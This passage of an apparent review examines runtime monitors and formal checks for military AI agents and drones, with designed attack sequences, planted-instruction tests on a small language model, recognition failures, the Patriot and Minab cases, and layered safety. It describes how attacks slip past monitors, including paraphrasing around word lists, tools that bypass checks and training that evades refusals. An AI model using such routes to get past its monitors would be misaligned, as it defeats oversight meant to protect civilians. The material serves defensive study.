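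Each call is permissible by itself, but together they break the law. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protection, and continuing to display the emblem is then improper use. It might also be perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust in a protected status, but that depends on intent, which a monitor can't establish, so the monitor blocks the crossing without judging it.

A guardrail that checks each call separately would allow all four. To refuse the fourth, a monitor needs a record of the first call, the text in the third and the aircraft's location. The same problem arises with disclosing information. If the agent opens a data feed to a coalition partner and later files a casualty record in a folder that the feed copies, it has disclosed the record without sending it.

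Engineers can write rules about sequences by listing forbidden combinations, as Kekatos and colleagues do, or by listing permitted ones. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language that lists permitted sequences. An agent may make a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. For the evacuation agent, the permitted sequence might be to request the marking, load medical supplies, cross the line and land. The policy would then block the ammunition at the third call, along with many tricks that nobody had anticipated. But evacuations rarely go to plan, and the agent couldn't divert to a second landing zone unless someone had written that into the policy.

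### One stream of events and three checks

The monitor sits between the agent and the executor and keeps a world model, a record of aircraft routes, landing zones, approvals, the location of each casualty file and the links between computers. It handles each call in the same way:

1. It translates the call into an event with a time, an actor, a tool, the details of the request and any labels, and adds the event to a single stream.
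2. It applies the call to a copy of the world model.
3. It runs a text check, a spatial check and a time check on the result.
4. It combines their verdicts.
5. If the combined verdict permits the call, it updates the real world model and the executor acts. Otherwise it discards the change and reports which rule and which checks led to the refusal.

Trying a call on a copy lets the monitor evaluate the situation the call would create before anything has happened. All three checks read the same stream, so their verdicts apply to the same event.

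The spatial check searches for paths through a graph, a set of points joined by links. Some points are places, joined by links whose lengths are distances in kilometres. If landing zones must be at least 4 kilometres from an enemy position, the check rejects a zone 3 kilometres away over open ground but accepts one 2.5 kilometres away if the only path to it runs through terrain that shields it. Other points are computers, grouped by who may see their data. A link has length 0 within a group and length 1 into another group. If the agent tries to open a channel from the medical network to an unauthorised partner, the check finds a path from the casualty record to the partner's computer and blocks the channel before any record moves.

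A temporal logic such as the one behind the time check can't replace this search in general. It can describe a path of one link, or of two, but no single formula covers paths of every length. Kekatos and colleagues concede that engineers could list every path in a small, known network. But the engineers would have to list the paths again whenever the network gained a channel.

The time check verifies that required events have already happened. An approval applies only to the casualty and partner it names, and only for a limited period, so permission to share one soldier's record with a hospital doesn't cover another soldier's.

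The text check reads free text to label records that contain casualty details, so that the other checks can protect them, and to find supposedly sanitised summaries that still identify someone. This version only matches the text against a fixed list of words.

Each check returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means the verdict rests on the word list instead of firmer evidence, such as an official marking or a logged approval. The combined verdict is the most severe of those from the spatial, time and text checks. By default the monitor refuses definite violations and passes presumed ones to an operator. Under a stricter setting, which Kekatos and colleagues call precautionary, it refuses both.

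Some rules should apply only in certain places. Crossing the front line is lawful, so the aircraft's position must not cause a refusal by itself. The ammunition rule therefore has a guard, a condition that switches it on once the aircraft is beyond the line. Adding a guard can never cause an extra refusal, which limits false alarms, but it can cause a missed violation if a position report wrongly places the aircraft on its own side of the line.

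### Nine designed attacks

The researchers wrote nine sequences of calls that each end in a breach, and nine lawful ones for comparison. They ran them with different combinations of checks:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Lawful sequences refused (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one of the three | 7 | 0 |
| Spatial and time | 5 | 0 |
| Time and text | 4 | 0 |
| Spatial and text | 3 | 0 |
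| All three, default setting | 1 | 0 |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0 | 0 |
| A guardrail that examines single calls | 6 | 3 |

The single-call guardrail has no memory, so it blocked the release of every casualty record, even with a valid approval, and missed most of the attacks.

In the one attack that got past the full set at the default setting, only the word list identified the record as medical. The monitor referred the call to the operator. The table lists this as a success for the attacker, though an alert operator might have stopped the call.

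The monitor refused the ammunition flight even at the default setting, although it detected the ammunition with the same word list, so the difference between a definite and a presumed violation is less clear than the four verdicts make it seem. A manifest that read "no ammunition on board" might also match the list, and the monitor could then ground a lawful evacuation without referring the decision to a person.

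The text check is useful partly because it labels records for the spatial and time checks. To see whether it did anything else, Kekatos and colleagues removed it and gave the other two checks correct labels from the start. Three attacks still succeeded. Nobody can label a summary before the agent has written it, and a label on a record doesn't show what a cargo manifest describes.

Although none of the nine attacks succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 29.9% at 95% confidence. Nine more attacks, on an agent that plans supply convoys, gave identical results, but the researchers deliberately copied these attacks from the first nine, so they don't double the evidence. The second test does show that the monitor is easy to adapt, since the new domain needed only about forty lines of new material.

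To bound the error rates more tightly, the researchers generated 400 scenarios for each domain by varying distances, the timing of approvals, the contents of records and the position of the forbidden step. The full set of checks missed no attacks (upper bound 1.8%) and refused no lawful sequences (upper bound 2.0%). Single checks missed 71% to 85% of attacks, and the best pair missed 28%.

The generated scenarios also exposed a bug. The monitor looked up approvals by partner when the agent sent a record, but by group of computers when it opened a channel, so it refused all 33 lawful requests to open a channel. The handwritten attack that opened a channel didn't reveal the bug because nobody had given any approval, so either lookup would have failed. The researchers fixed the bug, but all 400 scenarios came from seven templates of their own, and they say the results show robustness to variations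 on these templates, not coverage of attacks that nobody has imagined.

They also checked the time rules against MonPoly, a monitoring program that other researchers wrote. In the evacuation sequences, both programs found violations at the same six of the 32 moments. The spatial and text checks have had no independent comparison. The monitor needs about five microseconds per event, so speed is not a problem.

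### Agents that react to refusals

The calls in these tests were fixed in advance, but a real agent will try something else when the monitor blocks a call. Kekatos and colleagues first tested this with a small live language model, the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They ran 12 episodes under each of four conditions, with and without the monitor, and with and without a malicious instruction planted in the agent's input.

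With the planted instruction, the agent reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor (95% interval 25% to 75%) and in none with the monitor (0% to 24%), so the intervals narrowly avoid overlapping. Without the planted instruction, the unmonitored agent broke a rule once and the monitored agent never did, which is too few violations for a comparison. The monitor refused 4.6 calls per episode without the planted instruction and 2.4 with it, so most refusals occurred during ordinary work. A larger model might behave quite differently.

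For a controlled comparison, the researchers replaced the language model with a scripted planner that tries to evacuate an urgent casualty as fast as possible and is not programmed with the rules for sharing records. When the spatial check rejects a destination, the planner tries the next facility. When the planner fails the time check, it requests the missing approval and tries again.

Across 400 episodes, violations fell from 77% without the monitor to 0% with it (upper bound 1.0%), and completed deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. The monitor blocked at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of them the planner found a permitted alternative, usually with two extra tool calls, and in the other 60 it gave up because it could not reach a permitted facility.

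The script responds correctly to every refusal, so a language model might recover less often. Abandoning the 60 missions is also harder to accept than having a drone hold fire, because each mission involved an urgent casualty. A commander might well decide that sending a medical record to the wrong hospital is better than letting the patient die. The monitor would then have to pass the case to someone with the authority to decide, within minutes.

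*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks before each action can raise the share of tasks that agents complete, because the checks stop mistakes that would silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible to finish. A monitor probably reduces success most when a rule blocks the only way to the goal, as in those 60 episodes.

### Attacks that other people designed

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a set of attacks "designed against a specification will flatter it" and point out that an attacker could get past the word list by paraphrasing.

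Some of the same researchers ran a separate test on attacks that others had written. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings of civilian AI agents from public test sets through a monitor with five general rules, one of which forbids deleting anything without earlier approval. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in one set and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks in another. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

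These results are much worse than the evacuation results, though the comparison is not quite fair because the rules were general and the recordings rarely included approvals. Without approvals, a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, and the researchers admit that a keyword list would have done as well. For about half of the successful attacks in the second set, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call, early enough for an operator to step in.

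A headquarters that wants this kind of monitor must therefore log approvals in machine-readable form, including who approved what, for which object and when. Much military approval happens by voice or in free text, so logging it may take more work than building the monitor.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports cleaner results for a monitor that checks each call against the history of the task and refuses it if the check can't be completed. The researchers proved that the monitor's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. On customer-service tasks, five language models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it. Given the proof, that result is expected, as long as every call reaches the monitor. In a second, more informative experiment, the monitor cut the success rate of one kind of planted instruction from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks presumably worked because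 they broke no written rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such monitors, similarly cautions that "certified" means the monitor enforces its rules given fixed predicates, not that the agent is safe in every sense.

### Every action through the check

A monitor of this kind protects only against actions that pass through its check, and only if someone other than the agent issues the approvals it relies on. The researchers audited the evacuation monitor, found gaps on both counts, and closed them. They then added a test that attempts to store a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can store one, and passes only if every attempt is refused. They don't claim the audit found everything.

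Whether this condition holds depends on which tools the agent can use, so it can't be judged from the rules alone, however carefully they are written. When a headquarters connects its agent to a new database or messaging system, it has to repeat the test, even if no rule has changed.

### The four rules in a headquarters

A staff agent may draft the order that sends the drone, even though it doesn't fire weapons itself. A monitor can check the area rule by comparing the coordinates in a draft with the boundary. However, the text may contradict the coordinates, just as the manifest contradicted the cargo field. For example, an order might give a target inside the area but also tell the crew to "follow the convoy if it moves north", which might take the drone across the border.

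The hospital rule works in the same way, with the distance to each listed hospital in place of the boundary.

The agent has no camera, so it relies on reports to apply the surrender rule. A patrol might write that the men at the farm "have put their rifles in a pile and are sitting by the road", which a keyword list containing "surrender" would miss. A language model would probably understand the sentence, so engineers might use a second model to check the text. Its verdicts would still be presumptions, and a planted instruction that misleads the agent might mislead the second model too.

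The monitor can check that a commander has judged whether a strike is proportionate, though it can't make that judgment itself. The approval must name the target, the weapon, the time of the strike and the expected civilian harm. Suppose the commander approves a strike on a depot for 3 a.m., when the market next door is empty, and the agent later moves it to noon because no aircraft is free earlier. Getting the approval and changing the schedule were each proper on their own, but a monitor that ties the approval to the hour would block the new order until the commander had reviewed it.

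### What tests of a staff agent can support

Before anyone fields such an agent, evaluators have to test it, and their usual methods fit it poorly. Richard and colleagues collected their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and asked what each method takes for granted. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How a staff agent weakens it |
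|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two reassignments of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected an hour before it begins |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins later, with its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans |
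| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and a misreading of the commander's intent looks like a response to new intelligence |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Separate agents write sound supply and strike plans that assume different timetables |
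| An operator can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive fastest when officers have the least time to read them |

The seventh has some experimental support. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacking either of two models alone, and 43% of the time when combining them.

A runtime monitor avoids some of these problems. It checks each call regardless of what the agent remembers or intends, so the agent doesn't need to behave the same way twice. But the monitor still depends on the third assumption, because a newly connected system may give the agent a way to act that the monitor doesn't cover.

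Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They consider narrower claims supportable once the methods mature:

- The agent is trustworthy in one defined role under stated conditions, such as planning evacuations within one country.
- Evaluators can recognise an unsafe course of action even when the final answer looks fine.
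- The agent's most consequential actions pass a check against written rules before they take effect.
- The agent's variation from run to run stays within a range that testers have measured.

The evacuation monitor is an example of the third, and its event log would help with the second. For the second, evaluators often use another language model as a judge, which is risky. In one study that the review cites, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for sorting cases but not for certification.

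For the fourth, testers would run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. After deployment, they could also keep a frozen copy of the certified version, feed it a sample of the real messages, and compare its actions with those of the agent in use. If their actions diverge, the old test results no longer apply to the agent in use. An assurance case for a staff agent would therefore need an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing it.

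The review has limits. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and the researchers inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work, not from tests. Many of the methods they suggest exist only in preliminary papers, and nobody has validated them in a headquarters.

They also identified human supervision as a problem but did not assess how to provide evidence for it. This is the biggest gap for the evacuation monitor, which by default sends doubtful calls to an operator. Army Cyber Command currently has people check all of its agents' work while it decides which tasks the agents may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Approval rates are a poor guide to that decision, because they rise when an agent improves and also when officers stop reading its work. Richard and colleagues suggest recording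 how often and why operators reject recommendations. Evaluators could learn more by inserting a few recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many the officers catch.

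## When the environment differs from what was assumed

Monitors for drones and staff agents rely on data from cameras, navigation receivers, databases and recognition software. When that data is wrong, a correct rule can still allow an attack on a civilian.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A noisy sensor gives slightly different readings each time it measures the same scene. A position estimate varies by a few metres, or a distant face covers four pixels in one frame and six in the next. Engineers can measure this noise beforehand, and the drone can reduce it by observing the scene for longer.

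A situation is unfamiliar if the training, the tests or the mathematical model did not cover it, such as snow or a new type of truck. Looking for longer doesn't help, because the software misreads every frame in the same way. Rueß and Burton point out that nobody can fully specify an open environment, and that it can change after the designers have finished.

Deliberate deception includes camouflage, decoys, false navigation signals and fighters in civilian clothes. Accident statistics are a poor guide to deception, because an enemy who finds a trick that works will repeat it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises targets in radar images, calls for software that can withstand grainy noise, unseen imaging conditions and electronic jamming, which is a form of deception.

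Finally, the rules or the status of people and places can change during a mission, such as when a ceasefire begins, a commander withdraws permission, or doctors move into an empty barracks. Even if the drone's sensors work perfectly, it depends on this information reaching it in time from a headquarters or a doctor's phone.

### Flagging 19 combatants and 49 civilians

Even a recogniser with known and fairly low error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the drone also looks for combatants on foot and sees 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. Its recogniser has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of combatants, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of civilians unflagged. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 combatants and 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of the 68 flagged people, or 28%, are combatants.

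| Specificity | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 99% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because the drone would then flag 20 combatants and the same 49 civilians. The problem is that civilians far outnumber combatants in the village. On a test range with 500 actors playing combatants and 500 playing civilians, the same recogniser would flag 475 combatants and 25 civilians, so 95% of its flags would be right. A commander who sees the test report could easily expect 95% of its flags to be right in the village too.

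If this recogniser were connected to an enforcing monitor with the rule "release a weapon only against a combatant", the monitor would still approve attacks on 49 civilians, even though the rule matches the law of war and the monitor applies it to every release. A commander who knew the 28% figure could not lawfully accept this, because the Protocol protects people of doubtful status.

A second look helps if the errors are random. Of the 68 flagged people, the recogniser would flag about 18 combatants and 2 or 3 civilians again, so 88% of those flagged twice would be combatants. But if 20 of the 49 civilians carry rifles or long tools that look like rifles, the recogniser will probably flag them every time, and only about 46% of those flagged twice would be combatants.

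### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US air-defence system, had the same problem in the Iraq war. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets in addition to the nine real ones.

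Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. In the first incident, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened:

1. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.
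2. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
3. The radar display showed a missile heading straight for the battery.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

A British minister told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft while following its rules of engagement (Hansard, 2004). The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path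 changed.

The missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. If one friendly sortie in 100 had flown with identification equipment that did not reply, there would have been about 410 such sorties, compared with nine enemy missiles.

The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18% of Patriot engagements in the war, which matches two friendly aircraft and nine missiles. That is a very small sample, and the Patriot of 2003 used criteria that people had programmed, not a modern neural network. The automation also helped protect troops, as the board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the case shows that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a check on the facts, because the operators were trained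 to trust the software and had little other information. People also make this kind of mistake without software. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### Recognition software in new conditions

Modern recognisers are far more capable, but researchers still measure large losses in performance when conditions change. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) tested a neural network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on ordinary photographs of military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) covers drone detection, and *AegisBench* (2026) covers finding people in overhead images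 for search and rescue.

| Change in conditions | What researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New places (Shaya) | Vehicles named correctly | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Camouflage (Stein and colleagues) | Detection score out of 100 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Fog (*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*) | Drones found | 91.9% | 38.2% |
| Rain streaks (*AegisBench*) | People found | 89.1% | 85.5% |
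| Low light (*AegisBench*) | People found | 89.1% | 0% |

None of these tests involved a fielded weapon, and the camouflage photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground. A military drone might also carry an infrared camera, which should do much better in the dark. But the results show that losses vary widely between conditions. Rain barely affected the detector that found nobody in low light, so a single "robustness score" would hide the condition in which it fails completely. Glare raised another detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, which would make the base-rate problem much worse.

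Shaya also investigated why accuracy collapsed. When he blacked out the vehicle in every training and test image, the network still named 63.3% of the vehicles correctly, although guessing would give 2.5%. It had learned which vehicles went with which patches of ground. That clue was misleading in new places, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when he blacked out the background instead. Most of the loss remained, so the background was only part of the cause. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, with 16.8% accuracy on the full images.

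Accuracy also depended on the angle from which the radar looked down at the vehicles. When that angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Covering more angles in training did not help when the total number of images was fixed.

The most worrying result for weapons came when Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle but left that angle out for the other ten. At a 45-degree gap, the network misidentified 89.5% of images of those ten types as one of the 30. It named only 9% correctly, compared with 22.4% when it had no training images at the test angle for any type. Adding images of some vehicles at that angle therefore made the network worse at recognising the others. A military that collects thousands of images of enemy trucks and few of local ambulances could train a recogniser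 to call an ambulance a truck. The network still correctly named 69% of images of the 30 well-covered types, so its users might think it was coping with the new angle.

Training can prepare a system for changes that engineers expect. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs, which raised the score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a bit less than half of the loss. The score rose most for foliage and netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing software drew badly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though results varied enough between training runs that this could be chance.

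An enemy will also look for camouflage that engineers don't expect. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns computed to defeat vehicle detectors. The patterns worked at various distances and in different light, but fog and rain obscured them and made them less effective. The weather tests used an older detector, YOLOv3, so they are weak evidence about current military software.

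### Calibrated confidence

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right. For example, if the scores are calibrated, nine in ten of the images labeled "combatant" with a score of 90% show combatants. Neural networks often give scores that are too high. Engineers can correct this by comparing scores with true labels on images not used in training and rescaling the scores.

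A rule such as the ethical governor's certainty threshold needs calibrated scores, so that 95% of the people scored at 95% are in fact combatants. But calibration assumes that the drone will meet the same mixture of cases as in the calibration images. Suppose engineers calibrated the recogniser on equal numbers of combatants and civilians. A score of 95% then means odds of 19 to 1 that the person is a combatant. In the village there are 49 civilians for every combatant, so the odds fall to 19 to 49, a 28% chance. About 49 of every 68 people scored at 95% would be civilians, and all of them could pass the threshold.

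Engineers can adjust the scores if they know the new mixture, and the drone can estimate it from its own flags. If b is the share of combatants, the share of people flagged should be

0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

The drone flagged 68 of 1,000 people, or 6.8%, which gives b = 2%, the correct answer. This works only if the recogniser's error rates stay the same. If unfamiliar clothing reduces its specificity to 90%, it flags 98 civilians as well as the 19 combatants. The formula then gives b = 7.4%, so the recogniser's worse performance raises the adjusted score for a flagged person to about 60%, when the true figure is 16%.

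### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a new image differs from the training images. For example, it might compare the network's internal activations for the new image with those for the most similar training images. Engineers choose a threshold that, say, 99% of familiar images pass, and the drone holds fire or asks an operator when an image fails.

The threshold fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar images at 1%, but it can't fix the rate of missed alarms, because nobody has a representative sample of everything the drone has never seen. The method depends on unfamiliar things looking unfamiliar to the software. The software may raise no alarm for a new ambulance with the outline of a military truck, or for a good decoy, which is designed to resemble a familiar target.

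A new theatre of war can cause the opposite problem, too many alarms. If the drone was trained in forests and now flies over desert, nearly every image may fail the test. The alarms are correct, but the operator sees the same one all day, and a commander will be tempted to raise the threshold until the drone can attack again.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any recogniser's scores into a set of possible labels and attaches a guarantee to the set. For a 95% guarantee, engineers can proceed as follows:

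1. Take 999 images with known labels that the recogniser did not train on.
2. For each image, calculate how badly the recogniser did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort these 999 numbers and find the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If the recogniser gives "combatant" 75% and "civilian" 25%, the drone keeps both labels and holds fire. If it gives "combatant" 90% and "civilian" 10%, the drone keeps only "combatant" and may attack.

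The true label is in the set at least 95% of the time, because the new image's number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order and so has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee holds however the recogniser works. Even a bad one satisfies it, though the sets then become large and the drone rarely attacks. The only assumption is that the new image comes from the same source as the other 999.

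Even when that assumption is true, the guarantee may not be the one a commander wants. The recogniser in the village made 50 mistakes in 1,000, flagging 49 civilians and missing one combatant. Its single labels were right 95% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee, but 72% of the people it flagged were civilians.

A better version uses separate calibration images for civilians and combatants. Engineers could require that at least 99.9% of civilians keep the label "civilian" in their set. The drone would attack only people whose set contains "combatant" alone, so it would wrongly clear about one of the 980 civilians for attack. This holds whatever the mixture of civilians and combatants in the village. The method needs at least 999 calibration images of civilians, and with exactly 999, the threshold depends on the civilian who looked most like a combatant. A few farmers with rifles in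 those images could stop the drone from attacking almost anyone.

The method assumes that civilians in the new village look like those in the calibration images. Different clothing, tools and weather in a new theatre break this assumption, and an enemy can break it by choosing what the drone sees. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold in response to errors, but they need the true answer soon after each prediction. After an air strike, investigators may take months to establish who the dead were, if they ever do.

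### How each approach fails

A policy that has learned a constraint usually gives no warning when conditions change. It produces an action for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training. If a drone that learned to recognize surrender in a simulator fails to recognize a real surrender, its log will record an ordinary attack on someone who was not surrendering. The policy also has no list of assumptions that anyone could check, because they are spread across millions of weights.

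Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler version in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Engineers might train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical terrain. This scenario is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to test in every place where a commander might send the weapon.

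One advantage of a proof is that its assumptions are written down. The 300-metre safety strip in the proof of the area rule, for example, assumed that no truck does more than 20 metres per second. A truck that does 25 can cover 375 metres while the missile is in the air, so it could be 75 metres outside the boundary on impact. The drone can measure the truck's speed and hold fire if it is above 20, because the proof no longer applies. That check would miss a truck that is crawling along a track at release and then turns onto a paved road and accelerates. To cover that case, engineers would need to base the assumption on how fast the truck could go rather than its speed at release.

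Some assumptions are harder to check from the drone. A receiver that has locked on to false satellite signals may report a small position error while it is hundreds of metres off. To detect this, the drone needs an independent measurement, such as from an inertial system that tracks its accelerations or a camera whose images are matched to a map.

A monitor is most dangerous if it permits an attack whenever its sensors find nothing wrong. If it allowed weapon release when no civilians were visible near the target, and relied on the detector that found nobody in low light, it would allow every attack after dark. Software that misses drones in fog fails in the same way. It still accurately locates the drones it detects, so the operator's screen looks normal but shows fewer aircraft.

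Engineers can reduce this risk by making the monitor check that its sensors could have detected a person. For example, it could block release unless the image is at least as bright and clear as the test images. The same principle would have helped the Patriot crew, because the lack of a signal from an aircraft with broken equipment is very weak evidence of whose aircraft it is.

### Which failures show in time

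Many of these failures leave some trace before the weapon is released, though often not in the recogniser's own output.

| Failure | Possible warning | Weakness of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness, fog or glare | Brightness and contrast of the image | Keeps the drone from attacking on many nights |
| New terrain or viewing angle | Map position and camera angle | Covers only differences that engineers thought to record |
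| Vehicle missing from the training data | An unfamiliar-input alarm | Fails if the vehicle resembles a known one |
| False satellite signals | Disagreement with a second navigation method | A small, slowly growing error may stay below the alarm threshold |
| Good decoy or disguise | Usually none in a single image | Longer observation or other intelligence takes time |
| Changed status of a place | Age of the record | Doesn't show what has changed |
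| Surrender after launch | Video of the target | Useful only while the missile can still divert |

The simplest warnings rely on facts that don't require recognition. Shaya suggests that since a radar operator always knows the viewing angle, software could calculate the gap between that angle and the nearest training angle for each vehicle type, and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The British inquiry into the Tornado led to similar recommendations. An RAF commander called for a query and reply after every take-off to confirm that the identification equipment works, and for a cockpit warning whenever it fails. Either measure would have given the crew a chance to follow the existing procedures for aircraft with failed equipment.

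A warning is of little use to a crew that has no safe fallback, for example when an apparent missile is a minute away. The Defense Science Board also recommended measures set up in advance, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor lets a crew rely on where an object is, which is easier to determine than what it is, though an enemy who learns the route could use it too.

People can also ignore a warning. On 28 February 2026, two US cruise missiles struck the school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The site had been part of a military compound, but satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017. An analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026, so a monitor that checked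 targets against it would have approved the strike.

Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned; it processed the records it had. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, which left little time to recheck them.

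However, Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. These accounts rest on unnamed officials, and the US government has neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report. If they are accurate, an enforcing monitor could have refused every target whose record was marked outdated until an analyst had reviewed it. But commanders willing to skip that review to save time might also have ordered their staff to switch the monitor off.

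## Combining the three, and who may change the rules

An enforcing monitor can catch mistakes a drone still makes after training, and a proof can rule out coding errors in the monitor, so combining the approaches seems likely to work better than using one alone. How much better depends on whether the approaches fail for different reasons, and on who can loosen a limit or switch the monitor off.

### A layered design

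For the patrolling drone and the area rule, engineers could combine the approaches like this:

1. They train the drone with thousands of different boundaries, so that it rarely proposes a shot that would land outside.
2. They put a small program, the release check, between the trained software and the weapon. It permits a release only if the target is at least 300 metres inside the boundary.
3. They prove that the release check does this for every boundary and target position, and that no other program on the drone can alter it or fire the weapon without it.
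4. They add another small program that monitors the proof's assumptions during flight, such as the limits on position error and on how fast the target could go.
5. If an assumption fails, the drone holds fire.

The proof leaves out the neural network, so it stays valid however often engineers retrain the drone.

The program that monitors the assumptions also relies on assumptions. Suppose it detects false satellite signals by comparing the satellite position with one from an inertial system, which drifts by 10 metres a minute. After an hour the inertial position may be 600 metres off, so the comparison can no longer reveal a 200-metre error in the satellite position. The engineers would have to make the program stop using the comparison after, say, ten minutes, unless the drone can correct the drift by matching camera images to a map.

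### Does safety multiply?

The usual argument for layers is a multiplication:

1. Each check misses a small share of forbidden attacks, say 1%.
2. A forbidden attack goes ahead only if every check misses it.
3. A miss by one check does not make a miss by another more likely.
4. So two checks together miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

The 1% miss rate in premise 1 usually comes from tests, so it applies only in similar conditions. Training the drone can also make that figure wrong. Suppose an untrained drone would propose 10,000 forbidden shots, of which the release check would refuse 9,900 and miss 100. If engineers penalise the drone for every refusal, it learns to avoid only the shots that the check refuses. Training might then remove 99% of those and none of the missed ones. The drone would now propose only 199 forbidden shots, but the same 100 would get through, so the check would miss about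 half. Engineers can avoid this by penalising every breach in the simulator, where they know which shots are forbidden, whether or not the check catches it.

Premise 2 is false if an attack can avoid the checks, for example when the drone sends coordinates to an artillery battery. If 1 in 1,000 forbidden attacks avoids the checks, the overall miss rate can't fall below 0.1%, however many checks the engineers add elsewhere.

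Premise 3 is the independence premise, and it is the hardest to justify. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that check A misses × chance that check B misses when A has missed

If the checks are independent, the last number is still 1%. But suppose both checks rely on the same map, and A misses only when the map is wrong, for instance when it shows a school as a barracks. Then B misses whenever A does, the last number is 100%, and the pair misses 1%, no better than one check. Real checks will mostly fall between these extremes:

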